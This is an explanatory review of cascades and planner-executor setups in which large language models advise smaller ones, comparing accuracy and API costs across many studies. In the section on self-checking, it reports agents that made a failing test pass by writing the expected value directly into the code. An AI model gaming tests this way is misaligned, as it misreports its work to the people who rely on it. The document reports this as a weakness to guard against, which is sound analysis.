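A weak executor often does well if the plan is good, although a small model that struggles with the user's instructions may also struggle with the planner's. *PEAR* tests this on 84 tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. The planner breaks each task into smaller ones for the executor to carry out. The table shows the success rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 family, in which nano is the smallest model and mini the next smallest.

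| Planner | GPT-5-nano executes | GPT-5-mini executes | GPT-5 executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 57.7% | 48.7% | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 71.8% | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-5 | 72.3% | 69.4% | 68.1% |

Nano's success rate was 14.6 points higher when GPT-5 wrote the plans than when nano wrote its own. The pair also scored 4 points higher than GPT-5 planning and executing alone, but that lead is too small to show that the pair was better. Using mini as the planner helped almost as much. A stronger executor didn't make up for poor plans from nano or Gemini 2.0 Flash.

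This is one of the few results in which a small executor matches the large model, but it doesn't show that using the small executor lowers costs. *PEAR* reports success rates but not costs, and one task may need many calls to GPT-5 because the planner can revise its plan as results come in.

The executor mattered more in Google's Gemini family. Using plans from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 69.0%, while the older Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rate of 48.6%. Among DeepSeek's models, all four pairings of R1 and V3 scored between 75% and 79%, so the choice of planner made little difference.

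Success rates don't show whether the executor followed the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, September 2026) compared agents' actions with their plans. Each agent wrote a plan and then worked in the usual way, choosing one action at a time after looking at the latest result. A program checked whether the agent completed every step in the planned order, allowing extra actions in between. The same model planned and executed, so a mismatch between two models can't explain failures to follow the plan.

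Most agents did not keep to their plans. Gemma-4-26B, an open Google model, followed its plan's structure in 12.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The highest figure was 67.9%, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on web tasks. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 22% to 45% for three of the four benchmarks, but its table has lower figures.)

Gemma followed longer plans less reliably. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, it kept the structure of 92% of plans with fewer than four steps, 50% of those with four or five, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones. Longer plans have more steps to miss, but if the chance of missing each step were constant, Gemma would still have kept about 36% of the plans with six or seven steps. This is a reason to give small models short plans, although departing from a plan isn't always a mistake, because the plan may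 be wrong.

Oota and colleagues then replaced the general-purpose loop with software that forced the agent to follow the structure it had chosen, much as DisCIPL's programs control Llama. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the gain on ALFWorld may come from extra attempts, because the structure that worked best there, called search, carries out several plans separately and keeps the most promising result. The models also chose structures poorly. On every benchmark, each model would have done better by using the single most successful structure for every task.

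## How much is saved when the large model is consulted only on hard problems?

A cascade consults the large model only when the small model's answers look unreliable, since a plan is wasted on a problem the small model can already solve. On MATH-500, a cascade with plans has matched large models from 2024 while cutting API charges by 20% to 45%. The saving shrinks as the problems get harder, and these figures leave out the cost of running the small model.

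### How COPE decides when to ask for help

COPE, the system that Lee and colleagues built, can't check whether an answer to a math problem is right, so it relies on agreement. The small model answers the same problem eight times, and the system calculates

consensus = answers that match the most frequent answer / all answers

If six of the eight answers to the gold-coins problem are 203, the consensus is 75%. COPE works through up to three steps:

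1. The small model writes eight one-sentence goals and one solution for each. If at least 75% of the answers agree, COPE returns the most frequent one and pays nothing for the large model.
2. If fewer agree, the large model writes a guideline of one or two sentences. The small model reads it together with one of its own goals and writes eight new solutions. COPE returns the most frequent answer if at least half agree.
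3. If agreement is still below 50%, the large model solves the problem itself, using the guideline it has already written.

With EXAONE-3.5-2.4B as the small model and GPT-4o-mini as the large one, 204 of the 500 MATH-500 problems ended at the first step, 150 at the second and 146 at the third.

Agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a model can make the same mistake many times. In repeated runs, COPE accepted about 219 answers at the first step, and about 9 of them (4%) were wrong. Lowering the first threshold to 50% reduced the API cost by 18%, but accuracy fell from 74.4% to 70.0%. Voting among four answers instead of eight lowered accuracy to 71.4%, while using 32 was no more accurate than using eight. Lee and colleagues compared these settings on MATH-500 itself, so COPE's scores there may be slightly too high.

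### COPE's savings on MATH-500

The table shows accuracy and API cost per million problems for two small models and two large ones.

| Small model | Large model | Large model alone | COPE | API saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | GPT-4o | 75.2% for $5,025 | 75.8% for $2,766 | 45% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GPT-4o | 75.2% for $5,025 | 75.2% for $3,725 | 26% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% for $355 | 74.4% for $212 | 40% |
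| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% for $355 | 74.0% for $285 | 20% |

COPE's lead over GPT-4o is three problems out of 500, too few to show that it is more accurate. Lee and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o-mini experiment five times with EXAONE. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 73.3% to 75.5% for COPE and 72.7% to 75.0% for GPT-4o-mini alone. These intervals cover only the variation between runs on the same problems. A different set of 500 problems could move either score by about 4 points. Lee and colleagues claim only comparable accuracy at a lower API cost.

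The saving is larger with EXAONE because it is the better of the two small models. It scores 65.2% on its own with a majority vote, compared with 58.0% for Qwen, so COPE needs less help from the large model. With a weak small model, a cascade can even cost more than using the large model alone. This happened with FrugalGPT and two versions of an older voting cascade when Qwen was paired with GPT-4o, and none of them scored above 73%.

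The table also shows a larger saving without a cascade. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 73.8% for $355, 2 points less than COPE achieved with GPT-4o, at about an eighth of the API cost. Switching from GPT-4o alone to GPT-4o-mini in 2024 could have saved 93%, with seven more wrong answers in 500.

### What the plans add to the cascade

Lee and colleagues tested several reduced versions of COPE to find out which parts matter. All of them used EXAONE and GPT-4o-mini.

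| System | Accuracy | API cost per million problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 73.8% | $355 |
| Cascade without any plans | 71.2% | $265 |
| COPE without the first step | 73.4% | $248 |
| COPE without the last step | 71.8% | $50 |
| Full COPE | 74.4% | $212 |

Adding plans to the cascade raised accuracy by 3.2 points, or 16 problems, and reduced the API cost by 20%. The gain is probably real, since COPE's score varied by only about 0.9 points between runs. The cost fell even though the guidelines added to it, most likely because the small model's answers agreed more often and fewer problems needed a full solution from GPT-4o-mini.

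Some of the benefit may come from the small model's own goals rather than the large model's guidelines. The version without plans removed both, and a one-sentence goal raised Llama-1B's score by 5 points in another test. No version removed only the guidelines, so the contribution of the large model's plans to the cascade is uncertain.

Without its last step, in which GPT-4o-mini solves the remaining problems, COPE was slightly more accurate than the full cascade without plans, at less than a fifth of the API cost. Including that step added 2.6 points for another $162 per million problems. The remaining problems are the hardest to solve and the most expensive to attempt, and each extra correct answer cost about 0.6 cents, 13 times what GPT-4o-mini costs per correct answer when it solves everything.

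### The last step, waiting time and local hardware

About 28.7% of problems reached COPE's last step in the repeated runs. GPT-4o-mini calls cost $625 per million such problems, 1.25 times the $502 it would have cost to send them straight to GPT-4o-mini. The extra cost came from an earlier guideline that failed to settle the problem. These problems accounted for about 85% of COPE's total API bill.

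On harder tests, more problems take this expensive route. For AIME 2024, Lee and colleagues paired Qwen-2.5-3B with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The small model solved only 2 of the 30 problems by majority vote, and across five runs COPE reduced API costs by only about 4%. COPE's accuracy averaged 37.3% and Gemini's 31.3%, but the confidence intervals overlap here too.

COPE is also slower because its steps run one after another. On MATH-500, it took an average of 2.96 seconds per problem, 2.35 times as long as the 1.26 seconds GPT-4o-mini took alone. Lee and colleagues recommend it for work that can wait, such as processing questions in batches.

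These costs exclude the small model's computing. If the small model accounts for 2 of the 2.96 seconds and runs alone on the chip, renting an H200 at about a tenth of a cent per second adds 0.2 cents per problem. With EXAONE, COPE saves 0.23 cents per problem in API fees when the large model is GPT-4o and 0.014 cents when it is GPT-4o-mini. The rent would therefore cancel most of the first saving and be about 14 times the second. Sharing the chip among many requests would lower the rent per problem.

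In programming, COPE can check answers by running the code instead of relying on agreement. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, it accepted a program that passed the supplied tests, and separate hidden tests were used to measure accuracy. With GPT-4o as the large model, COPE scored 66.4% at a 74% lower API cost than GPT-4o alone, which scored 64.0%. However, COPE could try several programs and keep one that passed, while GPT-4o had only one attempt. ABC, a cascade without plans, scored 63.2% at almost the same cost as COPE, so most of the saving seems to come from having tests to run, with plans perhaps adding a few points of accuracy.

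### Shepherding: paying for part of an answer

Dong and colleagues call their system shepherding. It buys hints, the openings of the large model's answers, instead of plans.

Let F be the length of the large model's full answer and h the length of the hint. Using the same symbols for the other lengths and prices as before, a hint costs no more than a full answer from the large model if

(F − h)·L_out ≥ (q + h)·S_in + a·S_out

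This is the condition described earlier, that the tokens the large model no longer writes would have cost at least as much as the small model's work. The large model reads the question either way, so that cost cancels out.

Suppose a question is 100 tokens long, the large model's hint is 25 tokens, and a full answer from either model is 124 tokens. Dong and colleagues paid $0.79 per million tokens written by Llama-3.3-70B and estimated that running Llama-3.2-3B on their own chip cost $0.0058 per million tokens. Over a million such questions, having the large model write only the hint saves $78, while running the small model costs about $1.40. These figures don't account for accuracy. If the hint is too short for the small model to solve the problem, the money is spent on a wrong answer.

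The system therefore has to predict how long a hint each question needs. To create training examples, the researchers gave the small model no hint, then 10% of the large model's answer, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. They recorded the shortest hint that led to a correct answer. On GSM8K, 80.6% of the training questions needed no hint, and 1.3% remained unsolved even with 90% of the large model's answer. On CNK12, a set of Chinese school math problems, 46.7% needed no hint and 8.7% remained unsolved.

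Because so many questions need no help, the predictor first estimates the probability that a question needs a hint. If that probability is high enough, it then estimates how long the hint should be. When the estimated length exceeds a limit, such as 58 tokens in one GSM8K test, the system requests the whole answer from the large model instead.

Dong and colleagues tested two versions. In proactive shepherding, the predictor receives the question before the small model has tried it. In reactive shepherding, the small model first answers the question two or three times, and the predictor is used only if too few answers agree. In that case, the predictor also receives measures of the small model's uncertainty. The table shows the results and the total cost for 776 GSM8K questions.

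| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B alone | 73.0% | $0.0008 |
| Proactive shepherding | 80.9% | $0.036 |
| Reactive shepherding | 89.1% | $0.036 |
| ABC, a cascade without hints | 94.3% | $0.051 |
| Llama-70B alone | 98.0% | $0.104 |

Unlike the COPE results, these costs include local computing. They don't include the cost of training the predictor, which required ten calls to the large model for each of 7,473 questions. By a rough calculation, those calls would cost at least $5.50 at the same prices, so the system would have to answer about 63,000 questions before its savings covered that cost.

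### Why a 90% target is not parity

Reactive shepherding cost 65% less than Llama-70B alone, but it got about 85 of the 776 questions wrong, while Llama-70B got 16 wrong. For every 100 questions, it saved about 0.9 cents and added 8.9 wrong answers. If each wrong answer costs the user more than a tenth of a cent, Llama-70B alone is cheaper overall.

Dong and colleagues set a target of 90% of the large model's accuracy. On GSM8K, that is 88.2%, which allows almost six times as many errors as Llama-70B makes. Reactive shepherding was the cheapest system to reach the target on all four of their tests. On GSM8K, it cost $0.028, compared with $0.051 for ABC, which was considerably more accurate.

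The target can be easy to reach. In a second experiment with Google's Gemma models, the large model scored 96.0% on GSM8K, which set the target at 86.4%. The small model scored 86.2% by itself, two questions short of the target. Shepherding raised the score to 89.5% but cost nearly five times as much as using the small model alone.

On GSM8K and CNK12, no method exceeded the large model's accuracy at any setting. On the two programming tests, ABC, which doesn't use hints, matched the large model at its default settings. It solved 84.2% of HumanEval, one problem more than Llama-70B alone (83.5%), and cost 30% less. Reactive shepherding at its default settings cost even less but scored 77.4%. These results support using hints when a lower score is acceptable, but they give little reason to prefer hints to an ordinary cascade when the small model has to match the large one.

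### FLYBY-4B: training a small model to ask questions

COPE and shepherding use fixed rules or a separate predictor to decide when the small model needs help. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* describes FLYBY-4B, a small model trained to make this decision while it reasons. It was trained from Qwen3-4B and can query three stronger DeepSeek models.

The design is based on a distinction between two kinds of failure. In the first, the model can still reach the right answer, and further thought or another attempt may be enough. In the second, it needs a fact or theorem that it doesn't know and can't work out. To tell these apart, the researchers stopped models partway through a problem and sampled several continuations. If any succeeded, they treated the answer as reachable. When none succeeded, telling the model to reconsider helped much less than giving it relevant information.

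FLYBY-4B can request up to 128 tokens from the cheapest DeepSeek model, 512 from a mid-priced one or 1,536 from the most expensive. The DeepSeek model receives only FLYBY-4B's question, not the original problem, and the software rejects questions that copy too much of the problem's wording. This prevents FLYBY-4B from passing on the whole problem.

Training had two stages. The researchers first showed the model examples in which a single question had rescued a failed solution. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The reward was

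reward = 1 − λ × normalised cost, if the answer is correct
reward = 0, if the answer is wrong

λ sets how much the cost counts. A wrong answer gets no reward whatever its cost, so the model can't gain by giving low-cost wrong answers.

The test used 1,158 hard problems in mathematics, science, medicine and general knowledge. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts was right, and the average cost of all eight, including local hardware and API charges.

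| Model | At least one of eight right | Cost of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2% | 1.06 cents |
| Able to ask questions, but not trained to | 24.4% | 0.67 cents |
| One question to a DeepSeek model before reasoning | 34.1% | 0.86 cents |
| FLYBY-4B after the first training stage | 36.4% | 0.72 cents |
| FLYBY-4B | 46.0% | 0.74 cents |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.6% | 2.04 cents |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest model consulted | 56.9% | 5.01 cents |

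FLYBY-4B did better than Qwen3-14B at 2.7 times lower cost. It also cost less than the original Qwen3-4B, which suggests that a short question often replaced a long stretch of reasoning. Without training, access to stronger models added only about 3 points. Asking one question at the start, which is the closest equivalent to getting a plan, helped more but was still well behind FLYBY-4B. It fell further behind on harder problems, perhaps because the gaps in the small model's reasoning appear only once it has started work.

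The researchers also tested whether FLYBY-4B asked for help at sensible moments. On 50 problems, they compared letting it ask with forcing it to keep thinking. Asking raised its chance of success by 5.3 percentage points on average, while more thinking made almost no difference.

The comparison with Qwen3-4B exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers chose problems that Qwen3-4B solved at most a quarter of the time. A score based on eight attempts is useful only to someone who can recognise the correct answer among them. On a single attempt, FLYBY-4B solved 16.9% of the problems and Qwen3-8B solved 15.3%. A correct answer therefore costs about 0.55 cents with FLYBY-4B, less than half the roughly 1.26 cents with Qwen3-8B, although FLYBY-4B still fails on about five out of six attempts.

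DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained 11 points ahead of FLYBY-4B over eight attempts. The gap was widest in medicine, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.0% and FLYBY-4B scored 35.4%, but FLYBY-4B led by 4 points on research-level mathematics. Short answers to well-chosen questions seem to replace a large model's knowledge better in some subjects than in others.

### Anthropic's advisor tool

Long tasks give a model many more opportunities to consult a stronger one. In Anthropic's advisor tool, the cheaper Claude model decides when to call the stronger one. The advisor receives the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or an instruction to stop. It never uses tools or writes the final answer, and developers can limit the number of calls.

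The largest reported gain is on BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Haiku 4.5 alone scored 19.7% on 1,266 problems. With Opus 4.6 as its advisor, it scored 41.2%. Sonnet 4.6, the mid-priced model, scored higher than that on its own, but Haiku with the advisor cost 85% less per task.

Anthropic states that the pair trails Sonnet "by 29% in score". If this is a relative difference, Sonnet scored about 58%, and the pair's cost per correct answer was about 79% lower than Sonnet's. The pair therefore suits large volumes of work in which wrong answers are easy to detect or safe to ignore, though the arrangement didn't make Haiku as good as Sonnet or Opus.

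Anthropic promises "near Opus-level intelligence" in its announcement, but gives no scores or costs for Opus alone on any of its three tests. Without these, readers can't calculate how much of the gap between Haiku and Opus the advice closed, or whether using Opus for the whole task would have cost less per correct answer. Anthropic advises customers to include Opus alone in their own tests.

The programming result also may not be due to the advisor alone. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet with an Opus advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less. But Sonnet alone used adaptive thinking, a setting in which the model adjusts how much hidden reasoning it does, while the advised Sonnet had thinking turned off and received Anthropic's recommended coding instructions. The lower cost may come largely from turning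 off thinking, and the instructions may explain some of the higher score. A fair test would also run Sonnet alone with thinking off and comparable instructions.

The BrowseComp comparison is cleaner because every model ran with thinking off and Haiku didn't receive the coding instructions. Thinking was also off on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where Anthropic reports that advice raised Sonnet's score and lowered its cost. These results don't show whether advice would help as much if the cheaper model could reason at length first.

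### The cost of reading and the limits of self-checking

In long tasks, the text the advisor reads can cost more than the advice it writes. Mane (2026), a software engineer who runs AI agents, explains in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* that an agent usually resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history at every step. Mane cites an estimate that input makes up about 85% of the cost of a typical session.

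Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 advises on a task with 50,000 tokens of history and writes 1,600 tokens, including hidden reasoning. At list prices, reading the history costs 40 cents, or about 1 cent if it is all cached, and writing costs 6.4 cents. Shortening the advice therefore saves much less than it does on a single math question, and the amount of history the advisor has to read matters more.

Mane gives the cheap model work whose correct result someone has already specified, and sends decisions about what is correct to an expensive model. In Mane's own trials, a local model with 27 billion parameters came close to a leading model at making code changes that were already written down, but it was much worse at checking its own work. Mane set a task in which an honest attempt should end with a failed test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using models from one family, the agent made the test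 pass by writing the expected value directly into the code.

This is one engineer's experience, but it points to a weakness in any system that lets the small model decide when to consult the large one. A small model that has judged its work successful has no reason to ask for help. Having the large model check everything would fix this, but could cost as much as having it do the work. Mane instead shows the reviewer only the specification and the finished change, which are usually much shorter than the history behind them.

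### Adapted instructions and escalation in a banking test

Better instructions can also improve a cheap model without it consulting a larger one during the task. *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark that O'Reilly published on 4 December. Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model, since different models can make different mistakes with the same prompt. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured success and cost at three budget levels, on tasks not used for tuning.

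The 7% in the title therefore shouldn't be read as the saving from consulting a large model only when necessary. Adapting the instructions beforehand can reduce errors on every later task, whereas each escalation to the large model adds a charge. Measuring the effect of escalation would require running the same cheap model with the same adapted instructions, with and without access to the larger one.

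The costs cover running the models but not the developer's time. For example, if a developer who costs $100 an hour spends 20 hours adapting instructions, and the result saves 10 cents per task, it takes 20,000 tasks to recover the expense. The method also requires a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which is easier on a benchmark than with a real bank's customers.

In Quesma's *Tau² Benchmark*, Claude rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions for τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, and GPT-5-mini's performance rose by 22% without escalation to a larger model. If a study changes the instructions and adds an advisor at the same time, a gain from the instructions could easily be mistaken for a gain from the advisor.

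### Independent tests

Few, if any, independent studies report both score and cost when comparing a small model advised by a large one with the large model alone on long tasks. *PEAR* comes close, finding that GPT-5-nano with GPT-5's plans did as well as GPT-5 alone, but it does not report costs.

Software companies have tested systems that hand the whole task to a large model instead of asking it for advice. Braintrust (2026), which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, compared six ways of handling support tickets. Two methods that escalated tickets from a cheap model to a leading one resolved about 93% of them and cost less per ticket than always using the leading model. Methods that used only cheap models resolved 68% to 70%. A router with fixed rules matched the leading model's quality but cost more, so splitting the work between models doesn't always save money.

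LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to different models, tested a router that sends easier prompts to Haiku and harder ones to a more expensive model. On GSM8K, the router matched the expensive model's score at a fifth of the price. On MATH-500, it sent 19 of 40 prompts to Haiku and got three fewer correct answers than the expensive model, but 40 prompts are too few to measure a small loss of quality. It saved least on large programming tasks, where it correctly classified most prompts as too hard for Haiku. LiteLLM sells products that benefit from such results.

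Advice from a large model may also help little when the cheap model is newer and already performs nearly as well. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday computer tasks, such as working with messy files and conflicting sources of data. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about a sixth of the estimated cost. If advice from Astra raised Sol to Astra's level, Sol would pass about one more attempt in a hundred. Sol with advice would remain cheaper than Astra only if the advice cost less than about five times what Sol spends on the task.

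## Can one plan serve many problems?

A cascade calls the large model for every hard problem. If many problems need the same method, the large model can describe that method once, and the small model can reuse the description. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, reused plans raised most small models' scores by about 5 to 25 percentage points. The biggest gains came when all the problems were variations on a single type.

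Zero-Shot AgentInstruct, from Washington University in St. Louis, was an early version of using one plan for many problems. According to Architecture and Governance's *Language Agents Help Large Language Models ‘Think’ Better and Cheaper*, a large model read a dataset's name and a few sample questions without answers, then wrote one set of instructions for cheaper models to use on the whole dataset.

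### The break-even number of uses

With a reusable plan, the cost becomes

cost per response = s + K/m

where s is the small model's cost, including reading the plan, K is the cost of writing the plan, and m is the number of times it is used. If another method costs c per response, the reusable plan becomes cheaper after

break-even uses = K / (c − s)

In the earlier example, the large model costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and the small one costs $1 and $5. If the large model reads 1,000 tokens of material, reasons for 3,000 tokens and writes a 1,200-token strategy, the total is $0.11. Reading the strategy raises the small model's cost per response from $0.0053 to $0.0065.

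| Alternative | Cost per response | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| New plan each time, with 1,500 hidden tokens | $0.0469 | 3 |
| Large model alone | $0.0265 | 6 |
| New plan each time, without hidden reasoning | $0.0094 | 38 |
| Small model alone | $0.0053 | Never |

The last row changes if the strategy makes the small model's answers shorter.

*Write Once, Plan Many* (2026) gives an example that uses reusable programs instead of text plans. Building a program for one type of visual planning task cost $0.39 on average. Having a large model, Astra, write new code cost $0.17 per instance, so a program paid for itself on its third use. The programs also succeeded about 99% of the time, compared with 90% for the new code. They run without calling a language model, so s is close to zero, which isn't possible with a text plan.

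### One strategy for a whole class of problems

In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap*, Borro, Riddle and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o1 write strategies for o1-mini, which cost a fifth as much per token. They tested the strategies on BlocksWorld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. o1 received the rules, a solved example and a sample strategy for a different puzzle. It wrote a description of the puzzle, a list of constraints, general instructions and a list of likely mistakes.

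The researchers put this text in the prompt for 50 tasks with five or six blocks. When a solution failed, o1-mini received an error message showing where and tried again, up to four times. The feedback corrected individual solutions but did not change the strategy.

| Model | First attempt | After four retries |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini alone | 30% | 68% |
| o1-mini with o1's strategies (average of three) | 46% | 90% |
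| o1-mini with the researchers' own strategy | 98% | 100% |
| o1 alone | 88% | 100% |

The retries helped more than the error messages. When the researchers repeated only the original prompt after each failure, o1-mini still reached 89% with o1's strategies.

The strategies also shortened o1-mini's hidden reasoning by about 2,000 tokens per task, which saved 2.4 cents. Reading the strategy cost about 0.4 cents, so the net saving was 2 cents per task. Writing a strategy with o1 cost about 25 cents, so each strategy paid for itself after 13 tasks, even compared with using o1-mini alone.

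The researchers' own strategy was to take every tower apart and then build the goal tower one block at a time. This can take more moves than necessary, but it is easy to follow. On 20 tasks with 18 or 19 blocks, o1-mini solved 70% on the first attempt with this strategy and none with the best strategy o1 wrote. This suggests that o1-mini could carry out a good plan for these larger problems but hadn't been given one by o1.

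### The 20-point lead over GPT-4o

Borro and colleagues' best-known result comes from 150 algebra problems about exponential growth. In one, the volume of water that has evaporated from a pot quadruples every 2X hours, and the pot is empty after 8Y hours. The task is to find when 1/64 of the water has evaporated. Since 64 is 4 × 4 × 4, this happens three quadruplings before the end, at 8Y − 6X hours.

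o1 saw one similar problem and wrote a strategy for the whole type. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini then solved 95% of the problems, 20 points more than the stronger GPT-4o, for less than a tenth of the cost.

| Model | First attempt | After two retries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 56% | 85% |
| GPT-4o-mini with o1's strategies (average) | 80.7% | 94.7% |
| GPT-4o alone | 75% | 92% |
| GPT-4o with o1's strategies (average) | 88.2% | 94.9% |

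The 20-point lead comes from comparing up to three attempts by GPT-4o-mini with one by GPT-4o. The lead is 5.7 points on first attempts and 2.7 points, or about four problems, when both models get retries. The retries also relied on an answer key, because the researchers repeated only the problems the model got wrong. GPT-4o-mini did not overtake its planner, o1, which was nearly perfect on this test.

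The cost claim is better supported. GPT-4o-mini's tokens cost about a seventeenth as much as GPT-4o's, and it averaged at most 1.4 attempts per problem. If the two models' answers were equally long, GPT-4o-mini's would cost about 8% as much, not counting the cost of writing and reading the strategy.

### Reusable skills for agents

The quality of the reusable text also mattered in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test of "skills", which are folders of written instructions for a class of computer tasks, sometimes with scripts or examples. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, skills supplied by human contributors raised the average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5%. With the same agent software, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 47.2% of tasks with skills, while the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 passed 42.1% without them and 53.1% with them.

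Three leading models had pass rates 8 to 12 points lower when they wrote their own skills first than when they had no skills. Some of these skills contained errors stated with confidence, and the agents never found other skills when they started the task. Curated skills helped least in mathematics and operations research, by 9.7 points, and most in natural science, by 28.8.

### A library of instructions

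A single strategy can't cover a subject as varied as medicine. Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025), in *Big Reasoning with Small Models*, built a library instead:

1. Software converts each training question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and groups the closest questions.
2. GPT-5 reads up to five questions from each group and writes an instruction with background facts and reasoning steps.
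3. When a new question arrives, the software finds the five closest groups and adds their instructions to the small model's prompt.

For questions about when not to prescribe blood thinners, for example, an instruction might tell the model to check how each drug works, review the known dangers and compare the risks.

The researchers tested 13 open models on MedQA (medical exam questions), the law section of MMLU (a general knowledge test), and MathQA (math word problems). The table shows the average gain for the nine models with at least 3 billion parameters, and the results for the smallest model and one of the largest.

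| Test | Average gain, 3B and above | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 9.4 points | 73% → 83% | 30% → 19% |
| MMLU Law | 7.9 points | 53% → 65% | 31% → 20% |
| MathQA | 5.1 points | 79% → 91% | 10% → 7% |

With the instructions, Qwen3-14B scored higher on the medical and law tests than GPT-4o did without them. But Qwen used its thinking mode, and the instructions came from GPT-5, so this doesn't show that Qwen matched GPT-5, the model that planned for it.

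Some of the gains may come from better-formatted answers. On law questions, Mistral 7B scored 22% unaided and 38% with instructions. Guessing among the four options should score about 25%, so the unaided model probably often failed to return an answer in the required format.

### Why the smallest models gain less

A 1-billion-parameter model has to read about 3,000 tokens of instructions, work out which parts apply and follow several steps in order. Llama 3 1B's MedQA score also fell, from 30% to 22%, when it received passages from medical textbooks instead, which suggests that long prompts with irrelevant material are part of the problem. Longer instructions hurt some larger models too. One verbose style lowered Gemma-2 9B's average score by 17.5 points compared with instructions that had no set style or length.

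The 3-billion threshold is rough, since the researchers tested only four models below it. Qwen3-1.7B gained 15 points on MedQA, and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 10. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found larger relative gains for the smaller models in several commercial families, though those models are probably far above the threshold. The best level of detail also varies between models of the same size. In *Skill is Not One-Size-Fits-All* (2026), Gemma3-4B did best with concise skills and Qwen3-4B with moderately detailed ones, so a library that suits one executor may not suit another.

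### Retrieval over reasoning traces

A library can also contain reasoning a large model has already done. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) started with about 59,000 problems, mostly in mathematics, and reasoning traces from Google's Gemini-2-thinking. A cheaper Google model rewrote each trace as a procedure of at most seven steps, leaving out failed attempts. For each new problem, the software retrieved the three closest texts.

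The table shows the unaided MATH scores of four open models, including two trained specifically for mathematics, and how many points each kind of trace added or took away.

| Model | Unaided score | Change with raw traces | Change with restructured traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.9% | +2.2 | +7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.6% | +1.1 | +6.8 |
| OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B | 63.0% | −2.0 | +9.2 |
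| Mathstral-7B | 47.5% | −2.5 | +13.6 |

Restructured traces helped all four models. Llama-3.1-8B's gain was close to the 6.6 points it got from new Claude Sonnet plans in St Sauver's experiment, although the test sets and prompts differed.

Raw traces helped two models slightly and hurt the other two. The traces are long and full of detours, and the software cut them into 512-token pieces, so a model could receive the middle of an argument without its beginning. One stored problem asks how many coins someone flipped if the chance of at most one tail is 3/16. The full trace is 3,867 tokens long. The restructured version uses 391 tokens to write the probability as (1 + n)/2ⁿ, set it equal to 3/16, find that n = 5 works, and check that no other number does.

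### How similar are the stored and new problems?

In Alkiek and colleagues' library, most instructions were each based on a single training question. The MathQA library had 29,093 groups, averaging 1.03 questions each. When the researchers loosened the grouping slightly, the number of groups fell to 15,949, which suggests that many of the questions are near-copies. If the test questions are equally close to the training questions, the small model is often following a plan for almost the same problem. The researchers do not report checking for this overlap.

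The MedQA results are better evidence that one plan can serve several problems. Merging groups reduced the library from 8,414 instructions to 2,198, each covering 4.6 questions on average. Mean accuracy for the models with at least 3 billion parameters fell only from 61.1% to 59.3%, though the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell much further, from 45.3% to 35.8%.

A library of traces could also leak solutions to test problems. Arabzadeh and colleagues' restructured traces keep the final answer to the stored problem, which is harmless unless the test contains the same problem. The researchers removed stored examples that shared long runs of words with test questions, about 1.8% of the collection. This filter can miss reworded copies, and their detailed overlap checks don't cover MATH, a 2021 test whose problems may have been copied into other collections since.

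AIME 2025 and 2026 are safer tests because their problems appeared after the stored collection. With the best type of rewritten trace, GPT-5's score on them rose from 86.7% to 93.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 53.3% to 83.3%. Gemini's gain may not come entirely from better mathematics. On one problem, all eight of its unaided answers broke off before reaching a result, so retrieval may have helped partly by making answers short enough to finish.

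The researchers also tried random passages from websites, code and papers, but these didn't improve AIME scores for any of the three models tested. A stricter control would retrieve random math traces, to show whether the trace has to match the problem or any worked solution would help.

*SkillsBench* has the strictest screening of these studies. Before any human review, an automated check rejected skills that contained expected outputs, exact solution commands or numbers specific to a test task.

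### What retrieval adds to the bill

Retrieving instructions costs almost nothing, but the small model has to process them for every response. Five instructions of 600 tokens each add $0.0030 per response at the example's prices. A new 100-token plan without hidden reasoning adds $0.0041, so using retrieved instructions saves only $0.0011. A single strategy for every problem is cheaper to reuse, because it is shorter and the provider can often charge the reduced rate for cached text. Caching helps less with retrieved instructions because they change from question to question.

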